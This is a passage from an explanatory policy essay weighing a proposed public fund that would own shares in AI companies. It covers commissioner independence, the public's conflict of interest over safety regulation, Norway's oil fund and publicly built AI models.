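| Fiscal crisis | Weak | Weak: the state can spend the income itself | Moderate: large, locked accounts are tempting | Fairly strong: the state does not hold the money |
| Growth or inflation | Weak if fixed, strong if tied to capital income | Strong if the fund owns what is growing | Strong if holdings are diversified | Strong above the profit threshold, no payment below it |
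| Company relocation or restructuring | Weak: the tax base can move | Moderate: shares follow the company | Moderate, for the same reason | Weak: profits can move to another company |
| Sale by holders | Strong: there is no asset to sell | Strong for residents, though the state can sell | Weak unless the law bans sales | Strong: recipients have no asset to sell |
| Loss of free elections | Weak | Weak: rulers control votes and payouts | Moderate while courts work | Moderate if assets and courts are abroad |

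The entry for relocation depends on how carefully lawmakers write the rules. A shareholder keeps its claim when a company moves abroad, but its share shrinks if the company issues stock to other people. Sanders's bill would require a matching issue to the fund, so a company that gave its staff 10 million new shares would have to give the fund another 10 million. A company that moved abroad would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there. The bill makes an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country.

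Companies such as Google that also have other businesses would have to separate their AI businesses within 90 days. The telephone company AT&T agreed to its break-up, and the process still took about two years. Deciding which of Google's engineers, data centres and patents belong to its AI business would be at least as difficult, and any disputed asset could end up outside the fund.

The bill tries to limit elected politicians' control over the fund. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. But the president would choose them from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, so one party might control every list. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has also struck down similar limits on removing the heads of two agencies, and in 2025 it let Trump dismiss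 members of several commissions while they challenged their dismissal. A president who controlled the commission would control half the votes in every large AI company.

Personal shares would spread those votes among millions of people, making them harder to capture. A government that no longer faced elections could still take the shares by decree, but it would have to act openly against every owner.

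### Would the state protect the companies?

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims but think public ownership would make AI companies harder to control. They argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that a government with a large stake in a chipmaker would gain from selling more chips, just as private investors do, and so would have a reason to relax regulation, tolerate monopolies and ignore the treatment of workers. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because favourable policy would be worth more to them than the shares they gave up. Zuckerman (2026) likewise suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit.

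Voters would have the same conflict of interest. If a safety law reduced the value of AI shares by 10%, someone who received $1,000 a year from the fund would lose $100, while someone who lived on $10,000 a year from it would lose $1,000. The closer the dividend came to replacing wages, the harder it would be to pass such a law.

However, taxes create a conflict of interest too. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it gains when AI companies do well. Sanders and Schneier prefer a tax on data centres' energy use, but a government that relied on the revenue would want more data centres. The conflict is probably worse for a government that owns shares. Share prices reflect expected profits for decades ahead, so a credible plan to regulate can reduce the fund's value the day politicians announce it, long before tax revenue changes.

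In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Sanders writes that voting shares would let the government block company decisions that hurt people. His bill would allow the fund's directors to put public safety, workers' welfare and competition ahead of profit without being liable to other shareholders. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and could not use the fund to rescue a failing AI company. These rules would help, but Congress could still pay for a rescue with other money, and directors who gave up profits would reduce the public's cheques.

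Sanders and Schneier cite Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. Norway's record is mixed. It still produces a lot of oil and gas, but it has taxed carbon emissions from offshore production since 1991, and in 2019 its government decided the oil fund should sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil. An independent board can reduce political pressure without removing it, as the Hoover Institution essay on public funds concedes. Norwegian politicians still argue about which companies their fund should exclude.

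Spreading the fund's investments would reduce the conflict more. If AI companies made up a tenth of the fund, a 10% fall in their shares would reduce its value by only 1%, and the fund would gain from rules that stopped AI companies from harming other businesses. But the fund would capture less of the growth if AI companies ended up with most of the profits.

Sanders and Schneier would pursue influence and income separately. They want public institutions to build AI models that compete with private ones, as Swiss universities have done with Apertus, and they would share the wealth through taxes. Apertus performs worse than the leading private models but is more transparent. A public model could give people a choice of AI without making the government an investor in private companies. It would not give them an income, though, and a payment financed by an energy tax would still depend on Congress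 approving it.
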